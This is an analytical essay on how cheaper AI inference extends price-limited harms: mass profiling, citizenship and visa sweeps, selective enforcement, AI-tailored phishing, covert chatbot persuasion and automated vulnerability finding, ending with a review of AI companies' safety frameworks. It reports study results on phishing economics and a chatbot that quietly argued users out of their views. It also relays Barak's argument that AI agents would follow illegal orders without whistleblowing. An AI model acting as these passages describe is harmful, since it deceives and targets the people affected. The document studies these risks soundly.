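If a model reads a million students' posts for 50 cents each, officials still have to work out which of its accusations are true, and somebody has to act on them. The fourth step in the argument about falling costs is that these remaining expenses won't hold powerful actors back.

### Sorting out false alarms

The statistical objection starts from the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait an actor is looking for. Suppose an agency wants to find 1,000 people among 330 million. A model reads everybody's records, catches 90% of the people sought and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The resulting list has 900 correct names and about 330,000 wrong ones, so a person on it has less than a 0.3% chance of being someone the agency wants.

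The agency can check the list before it acts, and it would need to, because sending an officer to every flagged person would be unworkable. A better model could read each file on the list more carefully for $2 a person, or about $660,000 in total. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the correctly flagged people and 1% of the wrongly flagged ones. Caseworkers could then spend four hours on each remaining person, at $50 an hour. The table assumes that caseworkers are as accurate as the better model and that the first reading costs 1 cent a person.

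| Stage | People examined | Cost | Right names left | Wrong names left | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 330 million | $3.3 million | 900 | 330,000 | 0.3% |
| Second check | 330,900 | $660,000 | 810 | 3,300 | 20% |
| Caseworker | 4,110 | $822,000 | 729 | 33 | 96% |

The whole search costs about $4.8 million. Sending caseworkers straight to the first list would have cost $66 million for that stage alone. Cheap analysis therefore improves accuracy as well as coverage, because the agency can afford to recheck anyone it doubts. Even if the first model wrongly flagged 1% of people instead of 0.1%, the second check would cost only $6.6 million. The agency would still miss 271 of the people it wanted, and it would have read the whole country's records to find the rest.

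### Errors that survive checking

This arithmetic assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from errors in records that both models read. The second check can't remove those 33,000 people, and a third check of the same records couldn't either. After the second check, about 36,000 wrong names remain, and only one name in 45 is right.

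American states ran into this problem when they checked their voters' citizenship. The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system is a 40-year-old federal database that officials used mainly to check whether immigrants could receive benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) linked it to Social Security records and let states upload their entire voter rolls. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the government says the new version has checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, or 0.04%, as potential noncitizens. Even if every flag were wrong, the false alarm rate would be less than half the rate in the invented example.

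But many of the flags were wrong. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the system first checks Social Security's citizenship data, which is often out of date for people born abroad. Immigrants commonly get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their original entry may not be updated. In St Louis County, Missouri, the list of flagged voters fell from 691 to 133 after a revision. DHS had by then gained access to passport records, which probably explains much of the drop because passport applications provide separate evidence of citizenship.

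Texas had such a source. The state's driving licence agency keeps copies of the passports and other papers that people show when they register to vote there, but the secretary of state's office sent counties a list of 2,724 flagged voters without first comparing it with those files. When Travis County got the data, it learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. Across the 97 counties that had tried to verify their lists and answered a survey, more than 5% of flagged voters turned out to be citizens. The true share may be higher, because some people who never replied to a letter may also be citizens.

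A second database isn't always an independent check on the first. Texas's secretary of state, Jane Nelson, told federal officials in April 2026 that some driving licence records also listed people's citizenship incorrectly, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Someone who became a citizen after both agencies recorded their status could be listed as a noncitizen in both databases.

### Trusting the result

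A chain of checks is cheapest if the model's stated confidence is reliable, because the agency can then send only the doubtful cases to a person. Just Security cites a study of five language models that overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. If a model's reported confidence of 90% is 20% to 60% too high, the model is right only 56% to 75% of the time. Newer models may do better, and an agency can correct for overconfidence by testing a model on cases where it knows the answers. It could do that for citizenship but not for disloyalty, because it has no list of right answers for disloyalty. Even Lermen and colleagues' agent, which could decline to guess, got one name in ten wrong.

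Just Security also warns of automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as correct unless something proves otherwise. An analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a true flag than for acting on a false one. That is an argument from incentives, and I would want to see experiments on intelligence analysts before estimating the size of the effect. But something like it happened in Missouri, where state officials told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote before anyone had confirmed the results. When reporters asked the secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether this was a problem, he called it a "good point".

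### Automatic penalties

Arrests and trials are much harder to make cheap. Suppose an arrest takes two officers an eight-hour day each, and a trial takes 200 hours of other people's work. At $50 an hour, each case costs $10,800. A model that reads files faster does little to shorten the trial. Prosecuting the 762 people left at the end of the invented search would cost about $8.2 million, more than the search itself cost.

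Many penalties require no arrest or trial. A government can refuse a visa, cut a benefit or open an audit by changing an entry in a database, and a bank can close an account the same way. The person affected then has to find out what happened and object.

In March 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) checked the names of foreign students against the National Crime Information Center, a police database. Andre Watson, a senior Department of Homeland Security official, described the operation when questioned in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, checked just under 1.3 million names in two to three weeks. At $50 an hour, the employees' time would have cost between $40,000 and $120,000, or 3 to 9 cents a student.

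The comparison produced over 16,000 matches. Staff kept about 6,400 after confirming that the two records in each belonged to the same person. The State Department then revoked more than 3,000 visas. It returned one batch of 735 names in less than a day, and a DHS official took 15 minutes to order the termination of every student in it. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* says it remains unclear whether a review of the individual cases spared anyone.

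The government later found only 23 students whom it had confused with somebody else. So it was good at matching a file to the right person, but much worse at deciding what the file meant. The police database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. Akshar Patel, who brought the lawsuit, was in it because of a reckless driving citation in a case that had been dismissed. Patel had already told the government about it at least twice.

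Nothing in Watson's testimony suggests that a language model did any of this work. Ordinary software had already made the penalty easy to impose, at least where a police record could serve as the reason. A language model would let officials use reasons that aren't recorded in any database field, such as what a student wrote about a war.

Ending students' records led to expensive litigation. NPR's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reports that students filed at least 60 lawsuits and that judges ruled against the administration in dozens of cases. On 25 April 2025 the Justice Department said the government would restore the records. But the government then responded to the lawsuits by changing the rule that the students had relied on. Under a new policy set out in an internal ICE memo, the agency could end a student's record as soon as the State Department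 revoked the visa.

Visa revocations have since become far more common. By 10 August 2026, the State Department had announced more than 175,000 since January 2025, according to Greene's *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (2026). By 20 October the total had passed 300,000, according to CNA's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026). The average rose from about 300 a day before 10 August to about 1,750 a day after it. The department says most of the first 175,000 were for criminal activity. These totals show how fast a government can impose this kind of penalty when it wants to, but they don't show how officials chose the people or whether AI helped.

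An actor may also have a reason not to fix its errors. Suppose the invented benefits office has a model that flags 90,000 claimants, of whom 18,000 each owe $1,000. Having caseworkers check every flag, at half an hour each, would cost $2.25 million. The office could instead send all 90,000 a letter for $1 each and deduct $1,000 from anyone who doesn't prove the debt is wrong. If half of the 72,000 wrongly accused people fail to reply, the office takes $36 million that nobody owes it, twice what it recovers in real debts. Checking the replies from the other half, at half an hour each, would cost only $900,000.

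Texas did a milder version of this with its voters, telling counties to ask flagged people for proof of citizenship and to remove those who didn't respond. The burden of checking fell largely on voters and county clerks, with little on the state. In Denton County, 12 of the 84 flagged voters proved they were citizens. The county's elections administrator removed those who missed the deadline but feared that some of them had been eligible.

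### Finding an offence for anyone

People lose the partial protection of a low base rate when an agency searches for something common. If 70% of people have at some time broken a minor rule, perhaps on a tax return or a customs form, the test that produced 330,000 false alarms would correctly flag about 208 million people and wrongly flag 99,000. More than 99.9% of its flags would be right.

No agency could punish 208 million people, so its officials would have to choose. At the hearing on the student records, Judge Ana Reyes remarked that if the government deported everyone whom police had ever caught speeding, very few people would be left. Watson replied, "I don't know that we have the capacity at this present time". Watson may only have been a cautious witness in a difficult spot, but capacity is the limit that matters here. When nearly everyone is guilty of something and the state can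 punish only a few, who gets punished depends mainly on whom officials pick.

In the Complex Systems episode on practical obscurity, Patrick McKenzie made a similar point about the bank reports that FinCEN collects. McKenzie called them "a treasure trove of things that are crimes" and said most people wouldn't think of those things as crimes. One example is splitting a large cash deposit into smaller ones so that the bank won't report it, which is illegal even if the money was earned legally. McKenzie imagined officials asking a model for the worst thing it could find about a man named Bob. Garrison Lovely said the FBI had already searched messages collected under Section 702 for information on members of Congress, January 6 defendants and Black Lives Matter protesters, so neither political side can assume it is safe.

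Officials have always been able to search one enemy's records for an offence to punish. An investigator paid $50 an hour would cost $8,000 for a month on one critic's records, so investigating 10,000 critics would cost $80 million. An agent using Claude Opus to work through a claimant's file costs up to $30, and at that price investigating all 10,000 would cost $300,000. Selective enforcement is therefore a clear case of a harm that cost had limited, provided the penalty is also cheap to impose. If every case had to go to trial, the trials would cost $100 million, and the saving on research would matter much less.

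Accurate inference does not prevent selective enforcement. Each person punished would have done what the agency accused them of, and a better model would only find more offences. To prove unfairness, a defendant would need to know who else had broken the same rule and gone unpunished, but the agency would hold that list.

### Staff who might refuse

Watching a population closely used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in a country of some 16.4 million, or one employee for every 180 people and one informant for every 87. At the same ratios, the United States would need 3.9 million informants and 1.9 million employees, who would cost about $190 billion a year at $50 an hour.

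Having a model judge every American once a month, at 50 cents per judgment, would cost about $2 billion a year. Comparing this cost with the Stasi's overstates the model's advantage, because the Stasi's staff also opened letters, searched flats and interrogated people. Its informants also heard what people said in places where nobody was keeping a record, though phones have made such places rarer.

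A regime that depends on hundreds of thousands of people has to keep them loyal as well as pay them. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, argues in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that AI could remove this difficulty. AI agents would obey whoever controlled their training or instructions, even when the orders were illegal, and would not leak or blow the whistle. Barak adds that this would not require extraordinary intelligence, or advances in robots, because governments already have police.

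Barak gives the example of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. If AI agents replaced its staff, the agency's leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Even a well-behaved agent might take part, because it would see an ordinary audit and could not know why someone had chosen that taxpayer. A human auditor reads the news and may notice that every file on the desk belongs to a critic of the president. Barak points out that a language model runs only for the length of one task, so it never picks up that background.

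Missouri's county clerks used such knowledge to question lists of supposed noncitizens, which an AI agent with only the Social Security data would have had no reason to do. Brianna Lennon, the clerk in Boone County, opened a list of 74 people. The second person on it had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from one of Lennon's own staff, whose initials were on his form. Other clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues. St Louis's election board, on its lawyer's advice, refused to suspend anyone. Some 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state's House of Representatives to say there were better methods than SAVE.

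The agent could have objected if someone had also given it the registration forms. So Barak's point about context concerns who decides what models see more than what they can understand. An AI auditor that could search the news and read the full list of audits might well spot a political pattern, but an official running a political purge would be very unlikely to give it that list. Companies can also train models to refuse such work, and Barak wants them to track this risk as seriously as they track the risk of biological weapons.

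Human staff are a less dependable safeguard than this argument suggests, however. Nobody involved in the student sweep is known to have refused, though the police database plainly contained people who had done nothing wrong. The human workforce behaved much as Barak fears an artificial one would, perhaps because the officials in Washington were working through spreadsheets of strangers, whereas the county clerks knew some of the people on their lists. The sweep also took only 10 to 20 officials, and a government can usually find that many people who will follow an order.

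### How fast institutions change

Another reply to the argument about falling costs is that organisations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that swamped doctors with false alerts. On this view, an agency with a cheap model still has to connect its databases, rewrite its procedures and persuade its staff to use the results, which could take many years.

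In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further and deny that AI offers the prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which are ways of organising relations among people. If they are right, human managers will still run Barak's automated tax agency, and they can quarrel, make mistakes or talk to reporters. But there would be far fewer of them than there are auditors now, and it would be easier for a leader to choose them for loyalty.

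The argument about slow institutions is strongest where an organisation suffers from its own mistakes, as a hospital does. A doctor who ignores a bad sepsis alert is protecting a patient, and the hospital has good reason to want better alerts. The overhaul of SAVE, the DHS system for checking citizenship, moved quickly. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data within 30 days. An official said the department tested the new system and released it to users in two weeks. Until then, election officials had paid for each search and needed an immigration number that voters don't supply when they register. By September Texas had uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters.

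Kapoor and colleagues could fairly answer that linking two databases is much easier than rebuilding an agency around AI. The courts also slowed the system, though only after it had run for a year. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the new version of SAVE, finding that it broke federal privacy law. In September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use it again while the case continues. The majority wrote that the block kept officials from looking into individual voters before the November elections. Justice Jackson, in dissent, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens, whose registrations states might cancel by mistake.

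## Harms limited by price and harms limited by capability

States could always check one voter's citizenship by asking for papers. Linking SAVE to Social Security records let them check millions of voters, and people whom no official had reason to look at were then falsely accused. The argument about falling costs applies only to harms that somebody could already cause on a small scale.

### The one-person test

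A price-limited harm is one that an actor can already do to one person of its choosing but can't afford to do to many, so a lower price extends the harm to more people. A capability-limited harm is one that the actor can't do even once, whatever it spends, without a new ability. A lower price changes nothing until somebody supplies that ability.

| Harm | Actor | Could it already do this to one chosen person? | Main limit |
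|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling a dissident | Security service | Yes, with a few analysts | Price |
| Searching someone's records for an offence | Tax or police agency | Yes, with an investigator | Price |
| Fraud tailored to the victim | Criminal gang | Yes, with some research | Price |
| Political persuasion tailored to the voter | Election campaign | Yes, with a good canvasser | The voter's attention |
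| Finding a flaw in a program | Skilled hackers | Yes, for many programs | Price |
| Finding a flaw in a program | Criminals who can't code | No | Capability |
| Making a dangerous pathogen | Small group without laboratory training | No | Capability |

Whether price or capability limits a harm depends on the actor. A security service can spend a month working out who writes a pseudonymous blog, while a jealous ex-partner usually lacks the skill. An agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built, which can identify the writer for a few dollars, would make the search cheaper for the service and possible for the ex-partner.

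Making a pathogen takes trained people, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. A cheaper chatbot doesn't remove those obstacles, though one good enough to replace an expert might remove some. Cost per person is also a poor measure here, because an infectious disease spreads without anyone paying for each new victim.

### Why careful criminals ignored most people

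The distinction draws on the economics of computer crime. By 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many of them with poor security, yet criminals seemed to harm only a small fraction each year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, offers an explanation. Scalable attacks, such as mass emails, cost almost the same however many people they reach. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, reporting on Herley's talk, notes that sending ten million fraudulent emails costs hardly more than sending five million. Targeted attacks require work on each victim, so they are profitable only if the victim is worth much more than average and the attacker can tell in advance. Few people are rich or famous enough, so most never face a targeted attack.

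In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Herley and Dinei Florêncio give the example of a bank account that a thief could open by knowing the name of the owner's dog. If finding each dog's name took a dollar's worth of effort, and one name in 10,000 opened an account with $2,000 in it, a million names would cost $1 million and bring in $200,000. The thief would lose money even though the trick opened 100 accounts. If a model found each name for 4 cents, the million names would cost $40,000 and the thief would make $160,000.

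Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let criminals tailor attacks to millions of people. They tested the idea on half a million emails from Enron, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of 150 employees' messages and asking it to describe everyone that employee was writing to. From clues spread across many emails, it inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails would cost several thousand dollars. If the total were $3,000, that would be $20 per employee. A person who spent ten seconds on each email would need about nine hours per employee, which would cost more than $450 at the caseworker's $50 an hour.

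Language barriers also protected people. When Carlini and colleagues translated some of the emails, an older password-finding program found more than 300 passwords in English but only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The language model's count varied by only about 6% across ten languages. A gang could always have hired a translator to read one victim's messages, so this harm too was limited by price.

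Carlini and colleagues judged in May 2025 that some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely. If prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the Enron job would have cost a few hundred dollars by May 2026. But a blackmailer still has to negotiate with each victim, and a thief with a million passwords needs accomplices to receive the money. These steps limit what criminals can do with cheaper inference, as checking and enforcement limit what governments can do with it.

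### What tailored phishing costs

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Criminals used to send the same message to everyone or research a few valuable targets. Two experiments measured what happens when an AI model does the research and writing.

Heiding and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, sent harmless test emails to 101 people at universities. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 addresses at one university as part of its security training. The table prices human work at $50 an hour.

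| Experiment | Who tailored the email | Share who clicked | Cost per email | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Human expert | 54% | $25 | $46 |
| Heiding and colleagues | AI | 54% | 4 cents | 7 cents |
| Czybik and colleagues | Researcher | 24% | $6 | $25 |
| Czybik and colleagues | AI | 10% | 3 cents | 30 cents |

The click rates differ partly because the university had warned its staff about phishing a week before the emails began, and because Czybik and colleagues used smaller models that ran on a single graphics chip. Heiding and colleagues' groups had only about 25 people each, so the true rate for the AI emails could be from about 35% to 70%. A formatting error also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received one of those emails clicked. About 5 of the other 13 recipients (38%) clicked, so the comparison probably overstated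 the human experts' click rate.

In the larger experiment, people still wrote better emails. Their 100 messages took nearly 12 hours to write and produced 24 clicks, while the program's 3,310 emails produced 330 clicks, a rate of about 10%, at a total cost of about $100. A careful human was therefore more dangerous to any single victim, and the models' only advantage in that test was price. Emails that used no personal details had a click rate of about 4%, whether a person or a model wrote them.

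Surprisingly, the people with the most public information about them clicked least. Czybik and colleagues found that their models wrote vaguer emails when given more material to summarise. Greater alertness may also be part of the reason, since better-known staff presumably receive more fraudulent mail.

Most of the small cost of spear phishing with AI comes from researching the target. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that writing an email costs only 0.2 to 0.4 cents if the sender already has the target's details.

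Heiding and colleagues also estimated when tailored phishing is profitable. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate they borrowed from ordinary online shops because nobody has good data on fraud. An email with a 54% click rate is then worth about $1.72 to the thief. Writing one by hand takes an expert half an hour, which costs about $17 at the average American wage, so it loses money. The AI email costs about 63 cents, including a minute of the thief's time. Like the benefits office, the thief pursues people only when the expected return exceeds the cost, and most people have just become profitable targets.

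Building the tool costs an estimated $16,120, so a gang needs enough targets to recover that cost. For a gang in a low-wage country, the break-even number is about 9,900 targets, but it ranges from 2,800 to 46,000 depending on the assumed conversion rate. The estimate leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so real profits would be lower.

### Paying for a voter's attention

An election campaign can send a good canvasser to one voter's door, so tailored persuasion passes the one-person test. But the price of running a model is a tiny part of the cost of persuading someone.

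In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. In one, some participants discussed university fees for undocumented immigrants with a chatbot that argued for lowering them, and others watched a teacher make the case on video. Both methods raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later.

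The researchers then tried to get people to talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents for the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 permanently changes a vote, that is $74 per vote. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered the cost per vote to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site lowered it to $48. A free model would only have cut the $74 to $73.

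Chen and colleagues estimated that video advertising costs $100 per vote, but they assumed that the chatbot would work as well outside the survey as in it, while the video would keep only 1% of its effect. That 1% was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would lower the video's cost to about $7 per vote. The study therefore doesn't establish that chatbots win votes more cheaply than video ads.

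A company that already runs a popular chatbot wouldn't have to pay to reach people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a ChatGPT-like chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which would shift a vote on the policy by about one percentage point. One openly persuasive conversation on the subject moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

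The hidden persuader had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Those who did encounter it changed their views about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. Users also noticed something, because they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A more determined company could train its model to persuade, instead of only instructing it to, but Velez and colleagues point out that pushing harder makes the effort easier to detect.

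*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models are already more persuasive than human experts in written dialogue. That would make persuasion partly a matter of new ability, but better arguments would still only reach voters who are willing to join the conversation.

Lower costs may matter most in small elections. *Tailored Truths* (2025) suggests that cheap persuasion would open contests for local councils and district attorneys to many more groups, and notes that turnout in council elections is only around 15%. In a town with 20,000 voters, that is 3,000 votes. If 200 votes would decide the result and the campaign could tell who was going to vote, winning them would cost $9,600 to $14,800 at Chen and colleagues' prices. A property developer who wants a planning decision could afford that.

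### Flaws in software that nobody checked

Finding software flaws is limited by price for some attackers and by capability for others. Skilled hackers could always examine an obscure program, but the work wasn't worth doing when the program had only a few hundred users. Criminals who can't code gain a new ability when a model can find and use a flaw for them.

Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 browser extensions, small add-on programs, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported problems in 54. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. If each check took half an hour at $50 an hour, the 54 checks would add $1,350 and raise the cost to $540 per serious flaw. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for reports of similar flaws, so attacking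 these tiny programs was not yet worthwhile.

As with the benefits office, checking the findings cost more than the analysis. A model that can test its own findings removes most of that cost, and testing whether an attack works is much easier to automate than testing whether a student is disloyal. Models in 2025 could not reliably test their own findings, but they have since become much better at security work, so the price per flaw is probably far lower now.

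### When harm grows faster than coverage

A benefits office first examines the people most likely to owe it money, so each group it adds matters less to it than the one before. But in surveillance, examining the last people can make the most difference to everyone else.

Suppose 20 people want to organise a strike in private, and an agency reads the messages of a random 1% of the population. The chance that this sample includes nobody in the group is 0.99^20, or 82%. At 10% coverage the chance is 12%, and at 50% it is about one in a million, so a group can lose its privacy long before the agency reads everyone's messages. Real agencies don't choose people at random, so a group that includes a known activist would lose its privacy sooner, and one with no such links might keep it longer.

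Crowds also protect their members less when identification gets cheaper. If identifying a protester costs $200, a police force with $2 million can identify 10,000 people. That is half of a crowd of 20,000 but only 1% of a crowd of a million, so each person who joins makes the others safer. At 50 cents each, the same budget covers 4 million people, so even a crowd of a million no longer protects its members from being identified. Police still couldn't arrest a million people, but officials could cancel the visas of the foreign students among them.

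Fear of surveillance can also change the behaviour of people nobody is examining. Suppose being named at a protest would cost someone a $5,000 job bonus, and attending is worth $100 to them. They will stay at home if they think the chance of being named is above 2%. Raising coverage from 1% to 3% could keep everyone in this position at home, even though the police could name only 3% of a crowd.

People's behavior here depends on how much surveillance they think there is, and a government can raise that estimate by advertising its cameras. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Penney quote Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle predicting that citizens "will be on their best behavior" because of constant recording. They write that chilling effects, in which people censor themselves out of fear, are stronger when surveillance is personal, comes from an authority and leaves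 people unsure what will happen to them.

The essay offers no measurements. Penney's best-known evidence is a 2016 study of Wikipedia, which found a sudden fall in visits to terrorism-related articles after Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013. That fits the theory, since reading about al-Qaeda is legal and the news had only changed what readers believed about surveillance. But interest in such articles also rises and falls with events, and skipping an encyclopedia page is a much smaller loss than giving up a political cause. The study can't show how fear changes as coverage rises from 1% to 50%, because the news came all at once.

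Schneier and Penney worry most about lost social progress. They argue that attitudes to same-sex relationships and marijuana changed because people could break the old rules and show others that no harm followed. A system that punished every breach would have stopped them. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, whose author is gay, argues instead that acceptance grew partly because more people knew who was gay. Both can be right, since people who came out mostly chose when and whom to tell first, and an algorithm that identified them from photographs would have taken that choice away while the penalties were still in force. The essay recommends accepting harmless deviance and rewriting laws that don't match what people do, such as speed limits that most drivers ignore. That would reduce the harm, but legislators would have to act before enforcement became cheap.

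### Is price just another word for capability?

A rich enough actor can buy almost any ability. A small group that can't make a pathogen might manage it with enough money to hire a laboratory's worth of experts. The one-person test therefore has to specify both the actor and its budget, since a harm can change category when the budget grows. Some abilities, though, can't be bought at any price. Before phone companies kept location records, for example, no amount of money would have made it possible to trace a new suspect's past movements.

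The distinction is still useful because researchers have different evidence for each kind of harm. A price-limited harm has already happened to somebody, so they can find out what it cost, who was worth targeting at that price, and who else would be at a lower one. Nobody has yet managed a capability-limited harm, so they have to guess whether it is possible.

The objection that enough quantity amounts to a new ability is harder to answer. A government that can examine any one person still has to examine everyone to find an unknown dissident, because it doesn't know whom to choose. At $200 a person, having analysts examine 330 million people would cost $66 billion to answer a single question. No government would pay that, so a model that does it for a few million dollars gives officials a power they never had in practice. The one-person test correctly predicts that this harm will respond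 to price, but it can't measure how bad the result will be, because it covers only one victim at a time.

Better models are also the main reason prices have fallen. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably spot the affair in the Enron emails, so without that improvement no model could have done the job reliably at any price. GPT-4o mini, a small model, found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. A harm can therefore depend on a new machine capability and still be limited by price for the people who use the models.

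### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use cheap tools too. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails. It caught about 97% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to participants. Newer models should do better, but the gap shows that defenders have to choose the right model.

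Defenders also have to screen every email, and screening 1,000 cost $3 to $9. If one in 1,000 is a tailored fraud with an expected loss of $1.72, screening costs more than it saves. If one in 100 is, the defender spends 30 to 90 cents per fraud and saves money overall. Heiding and colleagues conclude that most models already save more than they cost as filters, which is plausible for people who receive a lot of fraudulent mail. Cheaper models will make filtering worthwhile for others too, provided someone installs the filters. The commercial filter at Czybik and colleagues' university flagged one of their 3,949 emails.

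Small targets often have no defender. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws to the makers of the browser extensions, one developer replied and fixed the program, and the others didn't answer. The developers could have used a model to find those flaws for the same price an attacker would pay, but most of them weren't looking for them.

Citizens have less to gain against a state, because they lack its files and its power to punish. A dissident can have a model rewrite a post to disguise its style, as one reader of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* suggested, but the facts in the post may still identify the writer. The essay proposes using the technology to catch officials who abuse it. At a cent per entry, a model could read all 12 million plate-reader searches in EFF's logs for $120,000 and pick out officers who kept looking up the same car. But someone outside the police would first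 have to get the logs, as EFF did.

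## Cost in misuse threat models

A gang that could already defraud one chosen person becomes more dangerous when each attempt costs less. Before releasing a model, the leading AI companies mostly test for a different danger, that the model would give someone a new ability to cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. They base these tests on threat models, which set out who might do harm, with what means and budget, against whom, and what stops them.

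### What the companies track

Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A framework describes which abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if a model has them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A risk that companies leave out of their frameworks may therefore be missing from the laws too.

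OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks two kinds of misuse: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. A model reaches the "High" level for weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without strong safeguards. It applies this treatment only to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

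The misuse thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could help people with basic scientific training, and another covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic leaves less extreme harms to its usage policy and its societal impacts research.

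Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". For each, Google asks how much more harm would be likely with a model than in a world without generative AI.

Companies have disagreed about whether to track persuasion as a risk. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. Five months later, Google added manipulation to its framework. A Google DeepMind representative said that the company's tests for manipulation include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

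OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand. Google also calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. It argues that manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself, so the threat doesn't justify very expensive security.

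None of these four documents has a category for surveillance or large-scale profiling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts to inform governments, has chapters on crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. The 2025 edition also discussed privacy, but the 2026 edition dropped it to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The new edition is meant to complement other work, such as that of a new United Nations panel.

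### Why profiling falls outside

Mass profiling does not meet all five of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, which require that the risk be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Profiling does well on the fourth criterion, that a harm be net new. An outcome is net new if nobody could achieve it with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A security service could always profile one dissident, but it couldn't profile a whole country for a few million dollars. OpenAI's definition therefore already allows for harms that were previously limited by price. Its "High" level for cyberattacks does too, since a model can reach it by removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of existing attacks.

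Profiling is also a plausible threat, and researchers have measured parts of it, but it falls short mainly on severity. A government that used a model to find and intimidate its critics might not kill anyone. Damage of $200 billion would require an average loss of about $590 for each of 340 million Americans, and nobody knows how to assign a dollar value to the harm of people staying away from a protest.

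The harm is also not immediate, since a government can collect files for years before it uses them, and a legislature could in principle order the files destroyed. That order would come too late for people officials had already punished, and a government that relies on the files is unlikely to give it. Still, a company applying the criteria as written would have good grounds for leaving profiling out.

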